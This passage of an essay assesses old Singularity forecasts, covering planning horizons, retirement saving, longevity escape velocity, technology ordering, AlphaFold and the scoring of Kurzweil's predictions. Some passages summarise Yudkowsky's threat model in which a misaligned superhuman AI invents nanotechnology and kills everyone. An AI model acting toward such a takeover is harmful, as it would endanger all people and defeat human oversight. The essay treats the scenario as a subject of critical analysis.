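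In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky quotes a "teenaged futurist", his younger self, who in 1999 predicted AI in 2020 and nanowar before 2015. He excuses the lack of probabilities because hardly anybody attached them to forecasts at the time. This is a fair defence of the 1999 message, but it doesn't cover the plan he published less than a year later, which gives a midpoint and two ranges for nanotechnology. Although that plan used the right format, its forecast failed because the ranges were too narrow and he had shifted the date in one direction in response to exciting news.

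One failed forecast made at twenty is weak evidence about anyone's later judgement, especially when a critic chose it because it failed. It is better evidence about the method, which would have misled an older forecaster just as easily. Yudkowsky has also disowned his early work, but his disavowal does not cover the 2008 chapter, where he still treated molecular nanotechnology as a serious danger and as something a powerful AI could develop quickly.

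### What success would have cost

In 1999 Yudkowsky thought that keeping an AI sane mostly meant not doing stupid things. If a truck hit him halfway through the project, he told Billy Brown, somebody else could probably build a sane AI by following his web page. He wrote in the plan that people could not afford to be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". He reasoned in those years that if moral truths exist, a superintelligence would discover them and act on them, and if they don't, an AI that killed everyone would destroy nothing of value.

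Yudkowsky gave this up in the early 2000s, when he saw that a mind can be extremely intelligent without caring about what people value. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how, in late 2002, he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realised what it would have done. He thought it would be vain to say he had almost destroyed the world, since he had never come close to building the AI, but he refused to use that as an excuse because he had fully intended to build it.

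Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter sets a standard that the plan could not have met. He wrote that if one AI can become powerful enough to overcome all opposition, somebody has to make a Friendly one on the first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. The plan would have given the core of an AI to every programmer who wanted it. The plan includes the rule that in any large group of people, at least one will do the thing you are afraid of, which Yudkowsky applied to nanotechnology but apparently not to his own software.

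By 2022, as Garfinkel reported, Yudkowsky was saying publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. If he was right, and if the plan had worked, nearly everyone alive would have died in about 2010 to prevent a war that had still not happened sixteen years later. People who think AI is much less dangerous will expect less harm from the plan, but even by their estimates it would not have been worth the risk, since nobody had nanoweapons in 2010 and there was nothing to gain by hurrying.

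That judgement relies on hindsight. Someone who believed in 1999 that nanowar was likely before 2015 and that a superintelligent AI would be good had strong reason to hurry. Both beliefs made speed look safer than it was. Yudkowsky later said he had been wrong to expect that the AI would be good, and events have shown that he was also wrong about the date of nanotechnology.

Nanotechnology still appears in his later warnings. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* examines one of his scenarios, in which an AI invents molecular nanotechnology and uses it to kill everyone with tiny self-copying machines. AI arrives before nanotechnology in this scenario, which is the order he worked for in 2000, and people die because of it. He offers the scenario as a lower bound on what a superhuman mind could do, so proving these particular machines impossible would not be enough to reassure him.

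## Planning up to a horizon

Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 set a deadline for one project, but he and others soon applied the same reasoning to everything else a person might do. If the Singularity was due by 2020 and nobody could know what came after it, a pension or a fifty-year research programme looked pointless. The expected date became a planning horizon, beyond which a person stops making plans.

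### The black hole and the bobble

The image behind this reasoning is the event horizon of a black hole. Vinge was writing about the Singularity by January 1983, in an opinion piece for the magazine Omni, and he built fiction around it over the next few years. *Vernor Vinge's Marooned in Realtime* (2009), a retrospective review, explains the "bobble" his stories depend on, an impenetrable mirrored sphere inside which time stops. In *Marooned in Realtime*, everyone on Earth vanishes except the people inside bobbles, who come out to an almost empty planet. In Brand's summary, they work out that inventions had taken years, then months, then days, and that the record then stops.

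According to Tropedia's *Across Realtime*, two of the characters are brothers who sealed themselves in a bobble to get rich from compound interest. Their plan assumed that banks would still exist, but when they woke there were none.

Vinge first encountered the horizon as a practical problem in writing fiction. He told Salon in 1999 that when he began writing in the early 1960s, he could easily come up with ideas that stayed twenty or thirty years ahead of events. In his NASA paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) put the lead at about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He wrote that writers of technically careful science fiction felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed superhuman beings millions of years ahead, but now even interplanetary stories seemed to belong to a time after the Singularity.

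Vinge was sometimes willing to look past the wall. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for Wired, Kelly (1995) asked him which date he would visit if he could travel to any time and return. Vinge chose fifty years ahead, or 2045, which was fifteen years after the end of the window he had given in 1993. He said that by then either the Singularity would have happened or people would know in detail why it couldn't, and that he would benefit from knowing which.

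In September 1998 Vinge agreed with other members of the Extropians list that someone who became superhuman would experience the singularity as an ordinary horizon, which recedes as a traveller approaches it, rather than a wall. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and "horizon" reminded him of earlier upheavals that people had been flexible enough to cope with.

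### Haste, and work not worth doing

Brand's 1999 essay is mostly about how people behave before they reach the horizon. He reported that some enthusiasts expected what they called the "techno-rapture" within a few years of 2035, and he argued that the prospect changes behaviour whether or not the event occurs. He wrote that people were already measuring the near future in months and the distant future in years, and that once they regard everything past the horizon as unknowable, haste becomes a virtue and recklessness becomes "swift and decisive action". Brand was helping to build a 10,000-year clock, which gave him reason to dislike short horizons. He gave no evidence beyond his own observation, but Yudkowsky's plan, published less than five months later, fits his description closely.

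Clemmensen had already drawn the most extreme conclusion in 1996. He wrote that if people could soon build his partnership of humans and computers, research in any other field was a waste of resources, because the partnership could discover within an hour whatever humanity would discover in five years. He reasoned that a purely rational society would therefore put everything it could spare into the project. He saw that this would be disruptive, so he went only as far as calling most human activity "make-work", apart from the project and keeping civilisation running.

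This overlooks the good that a discovery does before the Singularity arrives. A medicine that is ready five years earlier helps patients during those five years, even if a superhuman mind could later have invented it easily. The predicted date may also be wrong. Clemmensen expected the Singularity within ten years, and his argument implied that scientists should spend that time writing software. Some instead spent it testing the first vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer, which American regulators approved in 2006, as the ten years ran out.

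He also argued for building the superhuman mind quickly. If it turned out bad, delay would probably have achieved nothing, and if it turned out good, delay would have denied its benefits to everyone who died in the meantime. He thought trying to make the mind good on purpose was futile, because either another group would build one first or the attempt would make no difference.

A rough calculation shows how much Clemmensen's argument depends on that last step. In the early 2000s about 150,000 people died each day, or 55 million a year, out of a population of six billion. If a good mind would save all of them and a bad one would kill everybody, a year's delay would mean 55 million deaths, or 0.9 per cent of humanity. A year of careful work that raised the chance of a good outcome by even one percentage point would, on average, save more lives than the delay lost. Clemmensen's case for haste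 therefore works only if a year of care raises that chance by less than about 0.9 percentage points, and he gave little reason to think so.

In October 2001, members of the Extropians list argued about how far ahead to plan. Yudkowsky had suggested, as a mental exercise, pretending that everything you do with your life must be completely finished by 2008 to do any good. Spike Jones, who expected the Singularity to take about fifty years, quoted this back to him. Jones compared believers in the Singularity to Christians who expect the end of the world, and asked if there was a word for people who make no plans more than eight or ten years ahead. Yudkowsky replied, with some exasperation, that knowing how to plan for an eight-year cutoff did not restrict him to one, and that he could plan for a Singularity in 2008 and for one in 2020.

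That was a reasonable answer, but both of his dates were early. Yudkowsky had written in the same discussion that there was a 90% probability of the Singularity arriving between 2005 and 2020, or between 2005 and 2025 if nobody organised a drive for it. He called 2050 "beyond the fringes of probability" and not worth planning for, barring a nuclear war or a popular revolt against technology.

Some people applied such views to their personal finances. *What world are you going to retire into?* (2007) recounts its author asking Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute whether to save for retirement. "Of course not!" she answered. She agreed that it was good to have some money for now, but thought people would do better to spend their resources on self-improvement. The reasoning was that skill and reputation would still matter once nanotechnology had ended scarcity, but savings would not.

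### What a date does to a plan

Suppose that a project pays off only after the date by which someone expects the Singularity. Let *p* be the chance that the Singularity comes first, and *r* the share of the project's value that survives it. With probability 1 − *p* the project keeps all its value, and with probability *p* it keeps the share *r*. Its expected value is therefore its ordinary value multiplied by

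(1 − *p*) + *pr*.

For the brothers in the bobble, *r* was zero, so the multiplier is just 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.9, the multiplier is 0.1, and a project has to return ten times its cost to be worth starting. If *p* is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.5, and the project has to return only twice its cost.

Take someone who in 2001 could save $1,000 for 2021, at 5 per cent a year after inflation. The money would grow to $2,653.

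| | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, *r* = 0 | $265 | $1,327 |
| Worth saving $1,000? | No | Yes |

Yudkowsky's figure of 0.9 corresponds to the first column. If the right figure was 0.5, a person who used 0.9 would have turned down this saving, along with every other project returning between two and ten times its cost. At 5 per cent a year, money takes fourteen years to double and forty-seven to grow tenfold, so that range includes most saving for old age.

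The opposite mistake has a larger expected loss, but it falls on someone in very different circumstances. Someone who uses 0.5 when the truth is 0.9 spends $1,000 on something worth $265 and loses $735, while the overconfident person gives up an expected gain of $327. If the Singularity comes and goes well, the person who saved unnecessarily has missed $1,000 of spending shortly before becoming richer than anyone alive today. If it doesn't come, the person who saved nothing is old and poor. This is the ordinary case for insurance, and it favours saving even at a fairly high *p*. The argument fails only if the Singularity kills everyone, since the saver would then have done better to spend the money.

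The value of *r* matters as much as the date. If savings keep 30 per cent of their worth, the multiplier at *p* = 0.9 rises from 0.1 to 0.37, and the $1,000 is worth $982, almost enough to break even. *r* could also be above 1. One contributor to *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people who expect powerful AI soon should hold shares in AI and chip companies, which might return a thousandfold. If the chance of that is one in a hundred and the shares otherwise become worthless, the average *r* is 10, and the multiplier at *p* = 0.9 is 9.1, ninety-one times its value when *r* is zero.

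This exposes a gap in the horizon argument. People who refused to plan past the Singularity argued that nobody could know what lay beyond it. But to treat later plans as worthless, they had to know that *r* was close to zero, which is a confident claim about the world after the Singularity. Not knowing *r* supports only a weaker conclusion. A contributor to *Rational retirement plans*, a more recent exchange, summarizes one such conclusion, which is to keep saving because a pile of money will be useful in some futures.

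In April 2002, during a discussion of immortality and personal finance on the Extropians list, one member argued that *p* was irrelevant to an altruist, who need not care whether a Singularity was 95 per cent likely or 5 per cent. The altruist needed to consider only whether their own efforts could raise the figure by a thousandth of a percentage point, which, with six billion people alive, was worth 60,000 lives. The multiplication is right, but nobody could measure a change that small or even be sure of its direction. Yudkowsky decided in late 2002 that the AI he had once meant to build would have been a disaster, so by that judgement some of the effort he had called for would have made things worse.

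### Living long enough

Horizon reasoning made planning to stay alive more attractive, because anyone who expected death to become optional after a certain date had a strong reason to survive until then. In July 2001 Yudkowsky told the list that anyone under forty had essentially "a cast-iron guarantee" against dying of old age, and that he worried only about his grandparents. The oldest people who were under forty then are now about 65, so it is too early to judge his prediction.

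Kurzweil was less relaxed. In 2004 he and the physician Terry Grossman published *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, which describes three "bridges". The first is a programme of diet, exercise and supplements, based on existing knowledge, to slow ageing. It should keep readers alive until the second, when biotechnology will stop disease and reverse ageing. The second should keep them alive until the third, when nanotechnology will rebuild the body. Kurzweil, then 56, told the American Foundation for the Blind that the aim was to be in good shape when the more dramatic technologies came, not just to gain a few years. The Washington Post's *Kurzweil's Quest For Eternal Youth Sets Group Abuzz* (2004) reported that he expected therapies to stop and even reverse ageing within ten to twenty years, but no such therapy existed by the end of 2024.

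Suppose the first bridge halves a person's risk of dying at every age, which adds about eight years of life. It then gets people to the second bridge only if they would otherwise have died less than eight years before it arrived. Since 2006, Kurzweil's date for when medicine outruns ageing has moved eight to fourteen years later, enough to cancel the whole gain. Still, exercise and a good diet are worthwhile at any value of *p*, so the first bridge is a much safer plan than giving up one's pension. The evidence for taking hundreds of supplements a day, as Kurzweil did, is much weaker.

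Aubrey de Grey, a computer scientist who had taught himself biology, worked out the mathematics behind the idea. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), he noted that at the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. Medicine lowers the risk at any given age a little every year. If it lowered the risk by 10 per cent a year, the two effects would cancel out.

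Take a 60-year-old with a 1 per cent chance of dying in the coming year.

- If medicine stands still, the risk at 70 is 1 × 1.1¹⁰, or 2.6 per cent.
- If the risk at every age falls by 2 per cent a year, the person's own risk still grows by a factor of 1.1 × 0.98 each year and reaches 2.1 per cent.
- If the risk at every age falls by 10 per cent a year, the factor is 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99. At 70 the risk is 0.9 per cent, slightly lower than at 60.

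De Grey called the third rate "actuarial escape velocity", and later "longevity escape velocity". In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (2007), he wrote that total control over ageing would almost certainly take centuries, but that therapies giving middle-aged people thirty more youthful years would be enough for practical purposes, because researchers would use that time to develop the next set. He expected a sharp division between those who just missed the first therapies and those who just caught them. He calculated that if a 10 per cent yearly decline could continue indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

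The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on whether anyone can sustain a 10 per cent decline. Technology Review's *Do You Want to Live Forever?* observed that de Grey had never done a laboratory experiment in human biology. De Grey, then 41, thought his goal might be 25 years away, soon enough to benefit him. The magazine's companion piece, *Rewriting Life*, asked whether his claims were absurd and answered "Yes, of course it is", but conceded that recent breakthroughs made the subject worth discussing. De Grey's earlier milestone was to take mice that had lived two-thirds of their normal span and triple their remaining time. He gave this a high probability within ten years if the field received perhaps $100 million a year. Nobody produced such mice in those ten years, but his programme did not receive that much money either.

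De Grey was more careful about dates than most of these writers. In a talk recorded for the 2006 Singularity Summit (*Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed*, 2007), he gave escape velocity a 50 per cent chance within 25 or 30 years if the next ten were well funded, but said it could easily take a hundred. He called the 50 per cent chance "well worth fighting for". He also doubted that progress keeps to a schedule when people lose interest. He said aviation had gone from the Wright brothers to supersonic airliners but stopped short of flying cars because nobody could be bothered.

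Like Brand, de Grey expected people to react to the technology before it arrived. He predicted "pandemonium" once people believed, because of the mice, that ageing might soon end. They would spend far more on medical care and avoid dangerous jobs that society needs. Clemmensen worried that in the last few weeks before the Singularity, people who realised that their work no longer mattered might stop turning up, while everyone still needed food and electricity.

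De Grey's horizon leads to the opposite of Peterson's advice about money. He expected retirement benefits to disappear because nobody would be frail enough to need them, and a healthy person with centuries ahead has good reason to invest for the long term. Someone who believed in both escape velocity and the Singularity therefore had to decide which would come first before deciding how to manage their money.

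### Plans for more than one future

Vinge, who had done more than anyone to spread the idea of a wall, did not want people to plan for only one outcome. In *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, a talk to computer professionals, Vinge (2005) gave rules for "defending against futurology foolishness". He told them not to accept any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection, and to write several believable scenarios and watch for the symptoms of each. Twelve years earlier, he had himself used a hardware trend to predict when the Singularity would happen.

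He offered four scenarios. In the first, computers fail everywhere at once because so much depends on the same kinds of chip. In the second, hardware stops improving and programmers live with old software forever. The third is the Singularity, which he still considered the most likely outcome short of disaster. In the fourth, governments use cheap computers to enforce the law everywhere. He admitted that these scenarios could not cover every surprise, but they led to actions that a single forecast would not have suggested. For example, he wanted to guard against the first scenario by encouraging hobbyists who build machines without semiconductors. He thought they might save civilisation, though not many lives.

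In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk to Brand's Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) conceded that a Singularity makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. But if it doesn't come, he said, planning beyond the next fifty years could matter a great deal. He pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040, wondering where the Singularity was.

He then described three long futures without a singularity. In the first, the great powers return to a nuclear standoff, and a war ends civilisation in a single afternoon. In the second, a golden age, population falls peacefully and everybody becomes comfortable. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses after disasters and recovers each time. He found the third much more plausible than the second. He proposed research into longer, healthier lives, since people who expect to be alive in 500 years will care what happens then.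 He also proposed self-supporting settlements away from Earth, starting with making launches at least ten times cheaper.

Vinge added that space settlement would probably still matter after a Singularity. In the formula's terms, he was looking for projects with a high *r*, which are worth starting whatever *p* is.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) objected to the preoccupation with the Singularity. He shared many of Kurzweil's hopes but denied that they removed the need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change. He gave several reasons for working on other things. He argued that researchers who face an impossibly hard question learn to look for an easier one that somebody will have to answer first. He also thought that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. And since a few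 clever people were already thinking about the Singularity, he could add more elsewhere.

Aaronson wrote that, if forced to guess, he would say human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that not knowing how to build AI is different from knowing that it will take a long time. Powered flight, he argued, had looked fifty years off or impossible both a century before it happened and five years before. This was the better argument, and eighteen years later, with AI proving famous theorems, a guess of many centuries looks badly wrong. The argument also applied to Yudkowsky's own 2001 estimate of nine-tenths.

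Aaronson's reasons for dividing the work do not depend on his date. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, used the same principle against him, writing that people could not wait to fix every ordinary problem before turning to advanced technology, and had to do both at once. Neither recommended Clemmensen's policy of diverting everything to one project.

### Whether there is a horizon at all

Other critics questioned whether the wall existed. In July 1998 Hanson pointed out that any prediction gets harder the further ahead it reaches, whatever the starting date, but he objected to the stronger claim that prediction fails beyond one special time. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, later asked what was supposed to be new about an unpredictable future, since nobody could forecast the stock market either. Past generations had not foreseen mass literacy or the sexual revolution, and those changes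 had arrived gradually.

The comparison with the stock market is limited, because people who can't predict next month's prices still plan pensions around average returns over decades, and Vinge claimed that even the averages would stop applying. Hanson's objection is harder to answer, because a forecaster who is unsure of the date has no fixed end point to plan up to. Suppose someone in 2001 thinks that the Singularity, until it begins, has the same chance of beginning each year. A 90 per cent chance by 2020 then means about 11 per cent each year, and a 50 per cent chance means about 3.6 per cent. With *r* at zero, projects keep the following shares of their value.

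| Year the project pays off | 90% chance by 2020 | 50% chance by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 34% | 72% |
| 2020 | 10% | 50% |
| 2030 | 3% | 35% |

Neither column shows a sudden change at 2020. Uncertainty about the date works like a higher interest rate, making projects less attractive the later they pay off without ruling out everything past a certain year. Even the confident forecaster should start a project that pays off in 2030 if it is good enough, and should already doubt some that pay off in 2010.

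Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge for Wired, argued that the horizon was an illusion. In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), published on his website The Technium, he wrote that a steady exponential curve on an ordinary graph always seems to shoot upwards at its latest point. Extending the curve by ten years flattens the part that looked vertical and adds a new vertical part at the end. He made the same criticism of Kurzweil's chart of the shrinking gaps between major events in evolution and technology. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the chart's line to the present and found that the Singularity was happening now. Kelly wrote that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the chart in 1800 and concluded that it was happening then.

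Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, but denied that this made it harmless. When the early Internet grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000 in a year, a few thousand scientists noticed. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 20 million, on a curve of the same shape, and changed the world. He also rejected Drum's extension of the chart, because the chart measured time backwards from the present on a logarithmic scale, and a straight line on such a scale can't validly be continued.

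Kurzweil was right about the chart, and he answers the charge that every point on the curve is alike with his Internet example. But if the shape of the curve contains no date, the date has to come from a threshold outside it, such as the computing power of a brain. Those thresholds were the weakest part of his forecasts. Kurzweil also wrote that the Singularity was "not a discrete event", and that people could use their intelligence to say meaningful things about the world beyond it. Someone who accepted both statements would have no reason to stop planning in 2045.

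Kelly's last argument was that nobody living through the transition would notice it. He imagined a caveman trying to convince his puzzled friends that they had started talking. He predicted that life over the next hundred years would seem ordinary, and that people would recognise the change only by looking back. If he is right, people will still pay rent and draw pensions during the transition. He reposted the essay twenty years later, saying that people still had the same mistaken sense of a Singularity in progress.

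## The order in which things came, and how the forecasters scored

Kelly expected people to recognise the Singularity only by looking back. By December 2026, enough time had passed to look back at the forecasts themselves. Four of them cover most of the range of opinion.

| | Order | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1985–86 | AI that helps engineers, then assemblers, then nanocomputers, then general cell repair | General cell repair needs nanocomputers |
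| Vinge, 1993 | A superhuman mind, then everything else | The superhuman mind develops the rest |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Nanotechnology, then AI, unless people hurried | A superhuman AI would soon develop nanotechnology |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Genetics, then nanotechnology, then AI | Nanotechnology and AI speed each other up |
| Actual course to December 2026 | Powerful AI and narrow genetic treatments, but no assemblers | AI runs on ordinary chips and helps biologists |

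Drexler's row may surprise readers who know him for assemblers. He expected AI on ordinary hardware to help engineers build assemblers, and only extremely fast AI to come after them.

### What counts as arriving

Whether these writers got the order right depends on what counts as arrival. Here, biotechnology means giving a patient's cells new genetic instructions, AI means software that does skilled mental work, and molecular nanotechnology means building things by positioning atoms or molecules. Each could be said to arrive when it is first used, when it is widely used, or only when it does everything these writers hoped for.

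| | First use | Wide use | Full promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | 1990, a gene therapy trial | 2021, messenger RNA vaccines | An end to ageing: not yet |
| AI | 1980, a program called XCON | 2023, chatbots | Better than people at all mental work: not yet |
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2012, an experimental transistor (arguably) | Not yet | General-purpose assemblers: not yet |

XCON chose the components for customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, a job that had needed trained staff. The transistor that physicists in Sydney built around a single phosphorus atom is a doubtful entry because they relied on ordinary chemistry for much of the process.

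AI was used first, followed by biotechnology and then nanotechnology. Biotechnology came into wide use two years before AI, but AI would come first if spam filters and film recommendations counted as skilled mental work, so whether biotechnology came before AI has no firm answer. Nanotechnology was last by both standards. By a third and stricter standard, none of the three has arrived, so there is no order to check.

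Drexler correctly predicted that useful AI would come before assemblers. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both predicted that nanotechnology would come before AI, which was wrong by either of the looser standards. Vinge's order remains untested because no general superhuman mind exists to develop the other technologies.

### How much credit a correct order deserves

Three technologies can arrive in six orders, so a random guess has a one in six chance of being right. If four people each guessed at random, the chance that at least one would be right is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 52 per cent. A single correct order among four forecasters would therefore be weak evidence that any of them had skill.

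A partly correct order is even weaker evidence of skill. Ranking three technologies involves three claims, each about the order of a pair. If the standard is wide use, and nanotechnology does eventually come third, Kurzweil was right that genetics would precede both nanotechnology and AI, and wrong only in putting nanotechnology before AI. Three of the six possible orders get at least two pairs right. If the standard is first use, he was right about only one pair, and five of the six orders do at least that well.

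By the same reasoning, getting the order wrong is only weak evidence of poor forecasting. Yudkowsky's order in 2000 depended on a single pair of technologies, and a coin flip would have been wrong half the time. His confidence, which Garfinkel criticised, is a better reason to mark him down.

### AI without nanocomputers

How these writers thought the technologies depended on one another is better evidence of whether they understood them. The simplest dependence to test is whether AI had to wait for nanocomputers, and the AI of 2026, at least, did not. None of the four had quite said that it must, and nobody can yet check the weaker claim that nanocomputers would have brought AI sooner.

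Kurzweil's other link from nanotechnology to AI was nanobots that would scan living brains for engineers to copy. The engineers who built today's language models instead took a loose idea of the neuron from the 1940s and trained networks of such units on enormous amounts of text. They got this far without detailed brain scans, whether from nanobots or from the ordinary scanners Kurzweil also relied on.

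Better algorithms have recently contributed more to AI progress than better hardware, which makes it less likely that further progress depends on a new kind of computer. Reaching human-level AI may still require molecular computers or a better understanding of the brain.

### Protein structure: the best case for AI's help

Several of these writers expected AI to speed up the other two fields. Biology is a good test of this, because researchers in one part of it carefully recorded how well they were doing before AI came along.

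A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2020, after some fifty years of work, scientists had published roughly 170,000 shapes. Since 1994 they have held a contest every two years in which teams try to predict shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. The judges score each prediction out of 100, according to how many of its amino acids lie close to their true positions. They consider a score of about 90 as good as a laboratory measurement.

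The best team's typical score on the hardest proteins stayed at around 40 for a decade up to 2016. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and the second reached 87 in 2020. The second version's median score across all the proteins in the 2020 contest was 92.4. It typically placed a protein's backbone to within about a ten-millionth of a millimetre, roughly the width of an atom. The next best team's error was about three times as large.

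The scores were flat before 2018, so they would probably have stayed flat without AI. Biologists might have found another way to raise them, but nothing in their record suggested that they were about to.

In 2022 DeepMind and its partners published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly every one known to science. They rated about 35 per cent of the predictions as highly accurate and another 45 per cent as good enough for many purposes. By late 2025 more than three million researchers had used the collection. Like cheap sequencing, though, predicted structures do not shorten trials in patients.

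AlphaFold also depended on biology. DeepMind trained it on protein shapes that experimenters had already measured. To predict the shape of a new protein, it compares the protein with its relatives in other species, using databases that cheap gene sequencing had filled. If two positions in the chain tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch in the folded protein. The tools of genetics therefore came first and made the AI possible. Kurzweil also put genetics before AI, though for other reasons, but AlphaFold did not require nanotechnology in between.

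### The disputed enzymes

A case from 2026 is harder to judge. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted to edit genes. The agents searched for almost 20,000 hours in total, about as many as ten people work in a year.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN, October 2026). Anthropic had already said that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and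 that its biology team could not read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, New York Times, September 2026).

If Mestre is right about the overlap, the agents repeated in a day what a human team had already found. That would still save a lot of time, but it would not be a discovery people couldn't make. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, so the finding had not yet helped anyone treat a patient or edit a gene. The finding is much weaker evidence than AlphaFold, mostly because there is no record of how quickly people were finding such systems unaided.

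### Has AI sped up molecular nanotechnology?

AI has helped at the beginning of Drexler's route. In 2023 David Baker's group described an AI program that designs new proteins. When they used it to design proteins that stick to a chosen target, about one in five worked in the laboratory, roughly a hundred times the success rate of their previous method. Designers can now attempt in weeks work that used to require testing many thousands of candidates.

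AI has also helped with the other approach, which moves atoms and molecules with a microscope's needle. In 2020 researchers in Germany let a program learn by trial and error to peel single molecules off a silver surface. Two years later a group in Finland trained another to push single silver atoms to chosen places. Moving atoms had been slow and needed a skilled operator, so automating it removes an obstacle.

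Neither development has produced an assembler, or a long list of reactions that a machine can carry out by pressing molecules together. One possible explanation is that AI speeds up the designing and the handling, which were never the main difficulty if Smalley was right about the chemistry. Another is that AI good enough to help has existed for only a few years and few people have applied it to the problem. The second explanation is plausible, and Yudkowsky or Vinge would presumably give it, since they expected the great acceleration only from a mind well beyond the human level.

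### Kurzweil marks his own work

Scoring individual forecasts gives a larger sample than comparing the orders in which writers expected the technologies to arrive. Most of this scoring has focused on Kurzweil because he published long lists of dated predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world he expected in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, divided his account of 2009 into 147 predictions. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a couple of years, for a total of 86 per cent. He called 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He scored higher in an earlier assessment, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces. There he counted 108 predictions in the same book and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 per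 cent.

He graded his own predictions generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and his evidence that this was correct included jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that many flying weapons would be the size of small birds or smaller. He marked this essentially correct based on some prototypes and a reconnaissance drone with a wingspan of four and a half feet.

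Kurzweil defended the category of "essentially correct" with a scene from a film he was making, in which an AI fails the Turing test in 2029 but passes in 2033. The failure loses him his bet with Kapor. He asked whose view of the future would then have been right, since his critics expected such a machine centuries later or never. This is a reasonable argument about who understood the technology better. But it doesn't help someone who needs to know the date, and Kurzweil has always presented his dates as the distinctive part of his method.

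### Other people mark it

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online to rate them, because he wanted judges with no stake in the result. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". One person rated all 172 and another only ten. Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, but told the volunteers not to give him the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous statements.

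The nine volunteers rated 42 per cent of Kurzweil's forecasts true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through a website called Youtopia, rated 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded that Kurzweil's forecasts were surprisingly good but that his own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

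In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom rated every statement. The results were much worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the ratings as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. Volunteers gave the highest accuracy rating to the statement that a human underclass would still exist. The second highest went to a more impressive statement, that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

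In 2022 Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded Kurzweil's predictions even more strictly. He used Wikipedia's list of them, which one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited to support the 86 per cent figure. Luu read each prediction literally and found that 4 of the 59 he could judge were correct.

| Judge | Forecasts | Right or nearly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% |
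| Youtopia volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | 59, for various dates up to 2019 | 7% |

### Why the scores differ so much

Part of the gap comes from how people count. Kurzweil found 108 predictions in his account of 2009, then 147, and Armstrong found 172. Suppose a paragraph makes four independent claims, each with a 70 per cent chance of being true. A judge who scores the claims one by one will give 70 per cent on average, while one who requires the whole paragraph to be true will give 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. Neither judge has made a mistake, and the forecaster knew as much in both cases.

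Kurzweil wrote that neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by something like natural selection, would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this wrong because only neural networks were widely used. A reader commenting on Armstrong's assessment in 2020 gave Kurzweil credit for it, because in 1999 most people would have dismissed the part about neural networks. Luu was right that the forecast was false as written, but the reader's judgment is more useful for deciding whether Kurzweil was worth listening to.

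Vague words also make the scores less reliable. A judge has to decide whether a device is "common" when shops sell it or when most people own one, and Kurzweil usually chose the easier meaning. His judges may also not have known about some of the products he had in mind. He could correct that by showing them his evidence, though the jackets probably would not have changed many minds.

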